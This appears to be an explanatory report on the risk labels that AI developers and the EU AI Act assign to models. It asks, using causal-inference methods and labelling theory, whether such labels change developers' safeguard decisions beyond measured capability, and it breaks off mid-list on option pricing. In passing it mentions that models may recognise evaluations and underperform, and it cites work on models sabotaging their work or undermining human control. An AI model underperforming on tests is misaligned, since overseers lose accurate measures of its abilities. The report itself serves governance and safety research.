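# Risk labels on AI models and whether they change developers' decisions independently of measured capability

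## What is a risk label on an AI model?

A risk label is a class that an AI developer or a law assigns to an AI model to mark it as dangerous or potentially dangerous. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rates some of its models "High" or "Critical" in fields such as biology and computer security. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deploys its stronger ones under "AI Safety Level 3", or ASL-3. Google DeepMind checks its Gemini models against a list of "Critical Capability Levels". The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The companies' labels cover a few severe harms, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that accelerate AI research faster than people can oversee it.

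Developers attach safeguards to these labels: filters on the model's answers, limits on who may use it, and protection of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of ability to labels, and labels to safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the twelve frameworks that companies published after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul.

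Does a risk label change what a developer does, beyond what the test results would have led it to do? The question only makes sense if a label is different from a test result. Measured capability is a model's score on stated tests, under stated conditions, on a stated date. Several people have to make decisions before that score becomes a label.

### From test to label

Astra, the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical in cybersecurity, went through this process in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for the process, which starts with automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The testers try to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation) by using the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses,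 and the best software tools they can build around it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone outside the company may later find a better way to use the model.

Staff then compile the scores, with notes on how far to trust them, into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve attempts by specialists to extract harmful help, laboratory studies, or tests by outside evaluators. In making its determination, the group uses both the scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It also recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

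On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal evaluations of Astra "over the past few days" had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on those results and expert assessments, it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened its security controls, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new controls. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. Developers usually publish the details of such tests and safeguards in a system card, the report that accompanies a model's release.

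### Why a label is not a score

A capability threshold is a written description of the level of ability at which a framework attaches a label. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them without human help. Alternatively, it can meet the threshold by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Someone has to judge how many systems count as "many", what makes a target "hardened", and whether success against practice targets would carry over to real ones.

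The thresholds for weapons leave as much to judgment. OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to produce and use weapons of catastrophic potential. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold where actors with low to medium resources gain enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its separate threshold on novel weapons, assumes access to the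 best AI models of 2023.

OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory processes. A high score is evidence that the model can answer such questions correctly. But the threshold concerns whether a novice with those answers would end up with a working weapon, which the score does not establish.

Two developers with identical test results could therefore reach different labels without either breaking its own rules. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". When Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition.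 Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company may behave better or worse than its framework's score suggests. But Stelling and colleagues also found the commitments vague enough to make company decisions hard to predict, which makes it harder to tell what effect a label had.

### The labels in use late in 2026

The main labels differ in who assigns them and in how a model can get out from under them.

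| Label | Who assigns it | What it triggers | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Safety Advisory Group; leadership decides on safeguards | Security controls during development; in biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release | The rules on determinations list no step for withdrawal |
| OpenAI: Critical | As for High | Safeguards during development as well; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified measures that meet a Critical standard | As for High |
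| Anthropic: ASL-3 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Filters against weapons-related help; stronger protection of the weights | Anthropic may remove protections if it finds the model below the threshold |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | An "appropriate governance function" | A safety case before external release; a recommended level of security | Google DeepMind may relax the recommended security if comparable public models have less |
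| EU: systemic risk | The law, by presumption, or the European Commission | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | The developer may contest the class or later ask for reassessment |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI assigns these labels separately for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement, so Astra's Critical rating applies only to cybersecurity. The safeguards required for the same label can also differ by category. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls, whereas a High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse and, for large-scale internal use, safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully.

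OpenAI also allows itself to keep a label while lowering the safeguards the label requires. It can do this if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, provided that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, and that OpenAI stays more protective than the other developer. All of this describes the framework's second version, from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

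Until October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" to refer both to models and to groups of safeguards. Since then, it has referred only to the safeguards. ASL-2 is the baseline, with training to refuse dangerous requests and defences against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. It also adds more than a hundred security controls aimed at sophisticated attackers short of states, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the secure systems. When Anthropic announces that a model runs under ASL-3, the public reads "ASL-3" as a label on the model, and it works as one, although it is also the name of the safeguards.

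The current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, keeps the ASL terms for protections already in place but no longer defines future levels by lists of controls. It also describes thresholds in words, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections. A model reaches the higher threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. For models at that threshold, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider set of uses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a say in who sits on the board,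 only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. It sets an "alert threshold" below the level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it can reach the level between two assessments. An alert leads to a closer analysis and a response plan. The plan usually means safeguards, but if the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold instead. Once a model reaches the level, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) requires review of a safety case before an external launch. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels"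 for less extreme harms, with proportionately lighter treatment. The company does not name the body that decides. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but called the section on governance thin.

The EU's class is the only one of these that a numerical threshold can trigger. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train it. The threshold measures training computation rather than ability, so a more efficient training method could give a model below it the abilities of one above it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission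 may reject the argument, and it may also designate a model that falls below the threshold. A developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for reassessment.

Company safety frameworks are also part of AI regulation in the EU and California. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's systemic-risk duties by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation for not following them.

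The AI Act also uses the term "high-risk", which is easy to confuse with "systemic risk" but applies to uses of AI rather than to models. Software that screens job applicants, scores creditworthiness or decides on school admissions can be high-risk even if its model is small and could not help anyone build a weapon. Using a model with systemic risk in a chatbot that recommends recipes does not make the chatbot high-risk. This report covers only labels on models.

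### When the developer cannot rule out the threshold

A developer can apply a label without showing that the model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its first model under ASL-3, it explained that its policy required the higher standard if a model had reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under the second condition, the label applies unless the evidence establishes safety. A label that a developer applies on this ground is a precautionary label.

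A precautionary label depends on how good the tests are as well as on how capable the model is. No framework works this way, but a simple example would be a test that measured ability on a scale from 0 to 100 with an error of at most 10 points, and a threshold of 70. If the label required proof of danger, it would apply to models that scored 80 or more. If the developer instead had to rule out danger, it would apply to models that scored 60 or more, and those below 80 would carry it as a precaution. If the testers then halved their error, a model that scored 62 would lose its label, although the model itself hadn't changed.

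Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, so the model did not receive the label. But Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, similar to the one the policy required for models above the threshold.

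OpenAI's framework has no equally explicit rule in its section on determinations, which lists the outcomes as "crossed", "not crossed" and more research. Under the framework, though, staff should start on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal determination, and OpenAI used the words "cannot rule out" for Astra in August 2026. Google DeepMind includes this uncertainty in the definition of one of its thresholds. A model reaches the tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness" when its abilities mean the company cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. That level therefore has no separate precautionary status.

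A precautionary label can later be lifted or confirmed. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI declared Astra Critical 25 days after declaring that it could not rule out Critical.

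## What would it mean for a label to have an effect of its own?

A label has an effect of its own if the developer would have treated the same model differently without it. To make this exact, write the developer's decision as D(c, l). Here c is the model's capability, and l is 1 if the model carries the label and 0 if it does not. The decision can be anything that comes in amounts, such as the staff time that goes into safeguards or the number of days between training and release. The label effect is

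D(c, 1) − D(c, 0)

which is the difference the label makes while capability stays at c. The capability effect is the reverse comparison, in which capability changes and the label stays the same.

In an invented example, a developer labels every model that scores 60 or more on a test of hacking ability. One model scores 58, so it gets no label, and it receives 10 staff-weeks of safeguard work. Earlier unlabelled models suggest that each extra point adds one staff-week, so a model that scores 62 would be expected to receive 14. The next model scores 62, gets the label and receives 40. The label accounts for the extra 26 staff-weeks unless something else also changed at a score of 60.

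The estimated label effect depends heavily on the assumed rate of one staff-week per point. If the safeguards team becomes more cautious near the threshold and instead adds 5 staff-weeks for each point above 58, an unlabelled model scoring 62 would have received 30 staff-weeks, and the label effect would be only 10 staff-weeks.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also treats an outcome as depending on two factors that someone could in principle set separately. It defines the controlled direct effect of one factor as the average change in the outcome when that factor changes and an intermediate one stays fixed. A label usually follows from capability, so the label is the intermediate factor and the capability effect is a controlled direct effect. Under the definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), such an effect exists if changing the factor changes the outcome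 for at least one setting of the other variables. Suppose a developer gave every labelled model 40 staff-weeks of work, whatever its score, but gave unlabelled models more work as their scores rose. Capability would still have an effect, because it would change the amount of work when the label was absent.

The label effect also differs from the part of capability's influence that passes through the label, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* warns against confusing the two. In the example, a model that improves from 50 to 55 gets 5 more staff-weeks. None of them come from the label, since the model has no label at either score, but labelling it might have added 26 staff-weeks.

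### Why the label effect is hard to observe

No one can observe the same model both with and without its label at the same moment. Researchers often handle this kind of problem by comparing similar cases, such as two patients of the same age and health, only one of whom took a drug. But if the score alone determines the label, two models with the same score always have the same label. Every unlabelled model scores below 60 and every labelled one scores 60 or above, so comparing the two groups also means comparing weaker models with stronger ones. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) describes this as an extreme case of "lack of common support".

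In their main example, Turkey's 1994 local elections, fewer young women finished high school, on average, in municipalities that elected a mayor from an Islamic party than in those that elected a secular mayor. But in most municipalities, the figure tended to be lower anyway where the Islamic party's vote was stronger. Where the election had been nearly tied, more young women finished high school if the Islamic party had won, so the simple comparison had the direction of the effect wrong for these municipalities.

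### Where label and capability come apart

Close to a cut-off, models differ in label but hardly in score. A threshold comparison makes use of this. If nothing except the label changes abruptly at 60, a model scoring 59.9 shows roughly what would have happened to a model scoring 60 without the label. Lee and Lemieux (2010), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, write the simplest version as an equation with a constant, a slope for the score, a jump at the cut-off and a random error. With the invented numbers and no error, it is

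staff-weeks = −48 + score + 26 × l

and the jump of 26 is the label effect. An analyst who left out the slope and just subtracted 10 from 40 would get 30.

But there may be no models that score 59.9 or 60. The analyst then has to use models further away and extend the trend on each side to the cut-off, which again risks getting the trend wrong. The result also holds only near the cut-off. As Cattaneo and colleagues point out, an effect can be zero at the cut-off and positive or negative elsewhere, so a label effect of 26 staff-weeks at a score of 60 is little guide to its effect at 90.

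The comparison fails if developers can put a model on whichever side of the line they prefer. Lee and Lemieux give the example of students who need a certain test score to win an award. If students could choose their scores exactly, those who chose to reach the line might differ from those who stopped just below it. A developer has some control over its models' scores, since it decides how much elicitation to do. But if that control is imprecise, chance still decides which side of the line a borderline model lands on. According to *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell, who introduced the method in a 1960 study of merit awards, saw it as a substitute for a randomised experiment. Analysts can partly check whether chance was at work by looking at factors fixed before the test, such as how much computation went into training. If those also jump at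 the line, the comparison is suspect.

Another rule may take effect at the same threshold. *Regression Discontinuity Designs Based on Population Thresholds* (Eggers, Freier and colleagues, 2013) examined this problem in local government in France, Germany and Italy. If the mayor's salary and the electoral system both change at the same population, researchers can't attribute a change in outcomes at that point to either one alone. Similarly, if the AI developer also assigned every model scoring 60 or more to a larger safeguards team, some of the 26 staff-weeks might be due to the size of the team.

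A model can get a new label because the labelling rule changed, even if the model itself did not. Suppose a developer lowers its cut-off from 60 to 55, so that a model that scored 58 now gets the label, and safeguard work on that model rises from 10 staff-weeks to 39. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, perhaps because the safeguards budget grew. To allow for this, the analyst looks at a model whose label stayed the same. If work on an unlabelled model scoring 50 rose from 2 staff-weeks to 5 over the same period, the general increase was 3 staff-weeks, and the other 26 are the label effect. This assumes the two models would otherwise have followed the same trend. They might not have if the developer moved the cut-off because it learned something worrying about models that score between 55 and 60.

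Companies can also have different rules at the same time. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe a case from April 2026 in which two models were tested on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, introduced safeguards for its deployment and launched a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so Mythos Preview triggered no protocol under it, despite its higher score. Anterola and colleagues attribute the different responses to only one company having a formal threshold.

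That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The two companies differ in many ways besides their thresholds, and Anthropic could take precautions that its policy did not require. The scores are also not very precise. Anterola and colleagues note that 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. The same calculation for 6 in 10 gives about 26% to 88%, so the ranges overlap. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview had only 3 completions.

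When reviewers use their judgement to assign labels, two models with the same score may get different labels because different people reviewed them. *Leniency Designs* (2025) explains how to learn from such differences, using patent examiners as its example. If a patent office gives each application to the first available examiner in the right department, inventors get strict or lenient examiners by chance. Comparing how the two groups of inventors fare later then shows what difference a patent makes.

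Suppose an AI company assigned its reviewers this way, and a strict reviewer labelled 80% of borderline models while a lenient one labelled 40%. If the strict reviewer's models got 10.4 more staff-weeks of work on average, dividing 10.4 by 0.4, the difference in labelling rates, would again give a label effect of 26 staff-weeks. But the method only works if the reviewer affects the amount of work through the label alone. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might not meet this condition, because it also recommends the safeguards, and a stricter group might ask for more work whether or not it applied the label.

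### Other reasons for the gap

Reviewers may also know things about a model that its score leaves out. If specialists discover a dangerous skill by probing the model, that discovery may lead to both the label and the extra safeguard work. An analyst who sees only the score will then credit the label with work that would have happened without it. This problem is likely to be common, because capability tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Tiers*).

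In the simulated network attack, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when testers raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes), with no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the attack on one budget might do so on a larger one. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and underperform. Two models with equal scores can therefore differ in ability.

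Expected progress can distort the comparison in either direction. Caputo and colleagues recommend that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training, from the planned computation, data and architecture. The forecast would place the model in a preliminary risk tier, and the developer would start protecting its weights against theft straight away, before the model had a formal label. In the example, the unlabelled model's 10 staff-weeks might include such preparations, in which case the estimate of 26 would understate the effect of the labelling system as a whole. But the estimate would be too high if the developer expected the labelled model's successors to improve unusually fast, and both applied the label and built stronger safeguards for that reason.

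A model's commercial importance matters too. A developer is likely to test its flagship model harder than a minor one, which may raise the score, and to spend more on protecting it from misuse because more people will use it. Both could happen without a label. But a company eager to release a valuable product may cut safeguard work short, which would make the label's effect look smaller than it is.

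The label can also change the scores that an analyst later uses to measure capability. If the model that scored 62 refuses more requests after its 40 staff-weeks of safeguard work and scores 54 on a retest, an analyst who relies on the retest will expect 6 staff-weeks and credit the label with the other 34. The label might instead lead the developer to put more effort into elicitation. If the model then scores 70 on the retest, the analyst will expect 22 staff-weeks and credit the label with only 18. An analyst can avoid both errors by using the score that the developer had when it made its decision.

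Analyzing later models takes more care because a label can affect their measured capability. A developer might remove material about dangerous pathogens from the training data so that its next model stays below the label's threshold. The lower score would then be partly a result of the label, and an analyst who treated it as independent would miss this part of the label's effect.

### How a label changes a decision

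People who have not seen the test results or cannot interpret them, such as a board member or a sales manager, may learn from the label that a model is dangerous, though the testers learn nothing new from it. A label can also trigger a rule. Caputo and colleagues, for example, define risk tiers that specify in advance what safeguards a system in each tier will get. Finally, people may respond to what others will think of a model that its own developer labels dangerous, even if they know the test results and no rule requires them to act.

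In principle, researchers could separate these channels by shutting them off. A label gives no new information to staff who already have the full results and understand them. A label with no duties attached triggers no rule, and one known only to the safety team can't affect what customers or journalists think of the model.

One could object that a safeguard required by a rule isn't an effect of the label. Suppose the developer's framework requires at least 34 staff-weeks of work on labelled models, which accounts for 20 of the 26. The developer wrote that requirement because it thought models scoring 60 or more were dangerous. It could have written "60 or more" in the rule instead of a word like "High", and the model would have got the same work. On this view, the model's capability caused the work, and the label is only shorthand for a range of scores.

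But this objection doesn't hold capability fixed, as the question requires. If the developer had set its cut-off at 65, the same model would have got 14 staff-weeks. The staff-weeks beyond those 14 depended on how the developer chose to classify it. A label can have an effect of its own in this sense even though capability is the reason the model has the label.

The objection is right that the 20 staff-weeks are an effect of classifying the model and attaching duties to the class, and are not evidence that the word "High" influences anyone. The label's effect as information or as a social mark can account for at most the remaining 6. A legislator deciding whether to create a risk class with duties attached would want to know about all 26, while a sociologist studying how people respond to names might care only about the 6.

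Rules can also have no effect. If the developer would have spent 34 staff-weeks on a model scoring 62 anyway, a requirement to spend 34 changes nothing. Finding a safeguard listed beside a label in a framework therefore does not show that the label caused the developer to adopt it.

### Whether the response is too strong

Judging whether a developer did too much safeguard work requires a standard for how much a given capability deserves, not just a measure of the label's effect. Suppose a label raises the work from 14 staff-weeks to 40. If the model's capability warrants 30, the developer would have done 16 too few without the label and does 10 too many with it. If the capability warrants 45, the developer still does 5 too few with the label, but is closer to the right amount. The label's effect is 26 staff-weeks in both cases.

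Caputo et al. and Anterola et al. both propose using expected harm. For each type of cyberattack, Anterola et al. multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. They add up the results and subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. Then they adjust the total for how the developer releases the model. Compared with ordinary public access, they double it if anyone can download the weights and reduce it almost to zero if the model is used only inside the company.

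In one calculation, which starts from an estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. The reference point is $1 billion, a figure that a California law applies to a single incident. To stay below it, safeguards would have to reduce the exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would bring.

Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum threshold shared by all companies, each of which could set a stricter one. A model would need stronger safeguards once it had completed the 32-step attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts, each with 100 million tokens. No model had done this before 2026, so they regard the first completions as a real change in what AI can do. They say this reasoning does not depend on their estimates of harm.

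The estimated harm changes little at that threshold. A model that never completes the attack is estimated to add about $50 billion in harm a year, and one at GPT-5.5's level about $56 billion. Most of this comes from common crimes such as phishing. Even the weaker model's added harm is about 50 times the reference figure, so by this standard a developer that did little below the threshold and a great deal above it would be doing too little below it.

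These figures are illustrative. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs, including the adjustments for different kinds of release, as their own priors, and they cite no source for those adjustments. They also leave out the help that AI gives to defenders. If that help offset three quarters of the harm from the most common attacks, the total for a model like Mythos Preview would fall from $68 billion to about $31 billion. That is still far above $1 billion, so the case for strong safeguards on public access still holds. But working out how many staff-weeks to give a model would also require an estimate of how much harm each staff-week prevents.

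Anterola and colleagues could not propose even a provisional threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no record of attempts, success rates or casualties to check an estimate against. Researchers could still measure how a biology label changes a developer's decisions, but they have no comparable way to judge whether those decisions are proportionate.

Uncertainty also affects what counts as a proportionate response. Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer around each tier, wider where measurement is less accurate, so that errors don't put borderline systems in too low a tier. Under that approach, what the developer knew at the time can justify a precautionary label, even if later tests show the model was below the threshold.

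## Why do sociologists expect categories to change conduct?

In the invented example, a label added 26 staff-weeks of safeguard work to a model whose capability stayed the same. Sociologists have claimed for decades that categories have such effects, but they disagree about why. Most of their cases involve people or organisations that somebody else classified. AI developers usually label their own products, so the theories need some adjusting before they predict anything about developers.

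### Categories in forms and routines

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) studies classification systems ranging from the international list of diseases to the race categories of apartheid South Africa. Formal categories come with permits, forms and numbers, and with people whose job is to make cases fit them. Together, these direct what people do even when no one is thinking about the category. For example, a library book with the wrong catalogue number is very hard to find, even though its contents are the same.

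Bowker and Star call such categories "ordinarily invisible". People notice them mainly when they break down or someone disputes them, and changing them is usually slow and bureaucratic. In 1997 the US government decided to let people choose more than one race in its routine data collection, at a cost conservatively estimated at several million dollars.

People can act on a category without believing in it. Bowker and Star cite the anthropologist Allan Young, who observed that psychiatrists increasingly use the language of the DSM, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses, to communicate with each other and with their accounting departments, though they often don't believe in its categories. An engineer at an AI company could likewise think a model's "High" rating was a mistake and still complete every access form the rating requires.

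If this theory holds for AI developers, a label should matter most once it is built into the launch checklist, the access system and the budget. Two models with the same test results but different labels would go through different steps. Staff would also keep following those steps after the reason for the label had weakened, for instance because better tests had put the model below the threshold. It would count against the theory if staff reconsidered each model's safeguards based on its latest results. The labels may also be too new to have had this effect, since companies often revise their frameworks and people still argue about the categories in public.

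### Attention to what counts

For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school administrators and teachers about how they dealt with the annual ranking of American law schools in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. Reactivity is the tendency of people and organisations to change their conduct because others measure them. Espeland and Sauder attribute the schools' reactivity to two mechanisms.

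One reason is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into quantities on a common scale. Law school rankings, for example, put a school that trained corporate lawyers on the same list as one that taught working adults in the evening. Whatever counted towards a school's position then drew attention and money. Schools offered more scholarships to applicants with high admissions test scores, because those scores counted. Some moved applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes, whose students were left out of the ranking at the time.

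The other mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people make a judgement true by acting on it. Part of each school's rank came from surveys of its reputation. Many of the lawyers and academics who answered knew little about most schools, so they could fall back on the previous year's ranking. Applicants also preferred schools with higher ranks. Two schools that began almost equal could therefore end up with real differences in students and money.

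Interviews are good evidence of how administrators reasoned but weaker evidence of how much the schools would have changed without a ranking, because an administrator may blame the ranking for a decision that had several causes.

Commensuration applies fairly directly to AI developers, because a safety framework reduces many different abilities to one or two levels in a few fields. We would therefore expect developers to move testers and safeguard staff towards the fields that have labels and away from harms that have none, even where the evidence of danger is similar. This prediction would be wrong if harms without a label kept their share of the work after developers adopted a framework.

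The self-fulfilling prophecy applies less well to risk labels. A law school with a high rank can attract better students and become a better school, but a Critical rating doesn't make a model better at finding software flaws. If the rating leads to good safeguards, it makes the predicted harm less likely. Harm could become more likely if thieves learn from the rating which weights are worth stealing, though the developer would presumably respond mainly by increasing security.

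### How outsiders treat the label

Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963), a founding work of labelling theory, argues that deviance is a result of other people applying rules and sanctions to someone, not a property of the act itself. Becker sorted people into four types by whether they had broken a rule and whether others saw them as rule-breakers. These include the "falsely accused", who are seen as rule-breakers but have broken no rule, and the "secret deviant", whose rule-breaking goes unnoticed. The corresponding AI cases are a labelled model that lacks the dangerous ability and an unlabelled model that has it.

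Becker also argued that the label can produce further deviance. If employers and neighbours treat a known drug user as a drug user before anything else, they cut him off from ordinary jobs and routines, and he may have to rely on illegal ones.

For AI, the theory predicts that customers, insurers and officials will be warier of a labelled model than of an unlabelled one with the same test results. It also predicts that the developer will plan for this, perhaps by delaying a release or limiting access. If outsiders who had read both models' results treated the two models alike, Becker's mechanism would not be operating.

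The direction of the effect is less certain than in Becker's cases. A criminal record usually makes it harder to find a job, but a label containing the words "High capability" may lead buyers to think the model is good.

Zuckerman (1999), in *The Categorical Imperative*, described a penalty for fitting no category. In markets where critics guide buyers, a product needs reviews from the critics who specialise in its intended category. If they ignore it, buyers become unsure what it is and demand falls. His earlier working paper, *Categorical Imperative*, applies this to the stock market, where corporations are the products, industries are the categories and Wall Street analysts are the critics. Using data on public American firms from 1985 to 1994, Zuckerman found that a firm's shares traded at a discount to the extent that the analysts who covered its industries did not cover the firm.

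That finding has not held up well. Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, could not reproduce two of the three sets of results. Using data Zuckerman shared, they traced the discrepancy to a coding error in the original study and to differences between the analyst datasets. The results were also not robust across a broad range of plausible assumptions or in a later period. They concluded that there was too little evidence to advise firms to manage their analyst coverage. The mechanism may still exist in other markets, but the stock market data no longer give much reason to expect it among AI developers.

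Zuckerman (2017), in *The Categorical Imperative Revisited*, treats categorisation as generally useful for sorting and screening, and argues that the pressure to fit a category depends on what the audience wants. For example, a hospital that has to justify its choice of AI model might insist on a familiar risk class, while a programmer looking for an unusual tool might not care.

If this theory is right, developers would adopt labels that buyers and regulators already recognise, because a model that nobody can categorise would lose business. The companies' frameworks share a basic design, but their labels don't have direct equivalents in one another's frameworks, which is slight evidence against strong pressure to conform. A better test would be whether developers with unfamiliar labels, or none, lose customers to rivals whose models have similar capabilities and prices.

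### Kinds that react and kinds that do not

The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how people respond to being classified. In a looping effect, experts classify a group of people, the people learn of it and change how they act or see themselves, and the experts then have to revise the category. Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality disorder. Bird explains in *Human Kinds, Interactive Kinds, and Realism about Kinds* that, on Hacking's account, people with the disorder exist as a kind because of how doctors use the category and because patients are aware of it. People can also change a category by campaigning against it. Bowker and Star recount how gay and lesbian activists lobbied the American Psychiatric Association, which then stopped classifying homosexuality as an illness.

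Hacking distinguishes kinds that interact with their classification from kinds that are indifferent to it. Drabek (2010) explains the distinction using quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Perhaps physicists could have built their theory around other particles, but once they have the theory, a quark does not respond to being called a quark, whereas people can know and understand how social scientists classify them.

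An AI model is close to the indifferent end. Its developer has usually finished training the weights by the time the label is official, and calling the model High does not change its score on a fixed test. (A later model might learn about its predecessor's label from its training text, but that would be a question about the model's conduct, not the developer's.) The developer knows about the label, understands it and can act on it. *Cyborgs*, an essay on Hacking's distinction, discusses a similar pairing. The inventors of the word "cyborg" had in mind a feedback device with no self-awareness, attached to a human being, and the essay describes such devices as "truly indifferent kinds of things, attached to things of an interactive kind".

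Classifying something can also change it when it has no awareness, if people act on the classification. Dog breeders use a written breed standard to choose which animals to mate, and later dogs come closer to the standard without knowing it exists. Hacking claimed that only human kinds are interactive. Laimann (2020) calls this claim controversial in *Capricious Kinds*, and dog breeds suggest one reason to doubt it. Labels could change AI models in the same way. A company whose model gets a label might train its next model to stay below the threshold. It might also ask regulators to redefine the threshold, which would change the class itself.

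The looping theory therefore predicts that after a label takes effect, models or definitions will change more than technical progress can explain. For example, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so models might cluster just below that threshold. If developers' training plans and the definitions continued as before, there would be no loop.

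Hacking also thought that looping made human kinds too unstable to support reliable predictions. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, replies that some kinds studied in the human sciences, namely biological ones, are stable enough to do so. Similarly, an AI model's test results could remain a good guide to what it can do, even while its risk label made the developer's next decision harder to predict.

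### Formulas that markets come to fit

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied theories that help to make the markets they describe. In *Is Economics Performative?* (2006), he explains that calling economics "performative" means claiming that it does things, rather than only describing a reality it leaves unaffected. On the opposite view, financial formulas no more change behaviour than Newton's laws changed the way apples fall. Maki's *Saving Austin from MacKenzie* quotes this description of the view from the sociologist Michel Callon, who disputes it.

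MacKenzie's main case is the pricing of options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, for example $50, by or on a certain date. The formula that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton developed in the early 1970s calculates what the option is worth from five numbers:

- the current share price
- the fixed price
- the time remaining
- the interest rate
- the volatility, or how much the share price swings.

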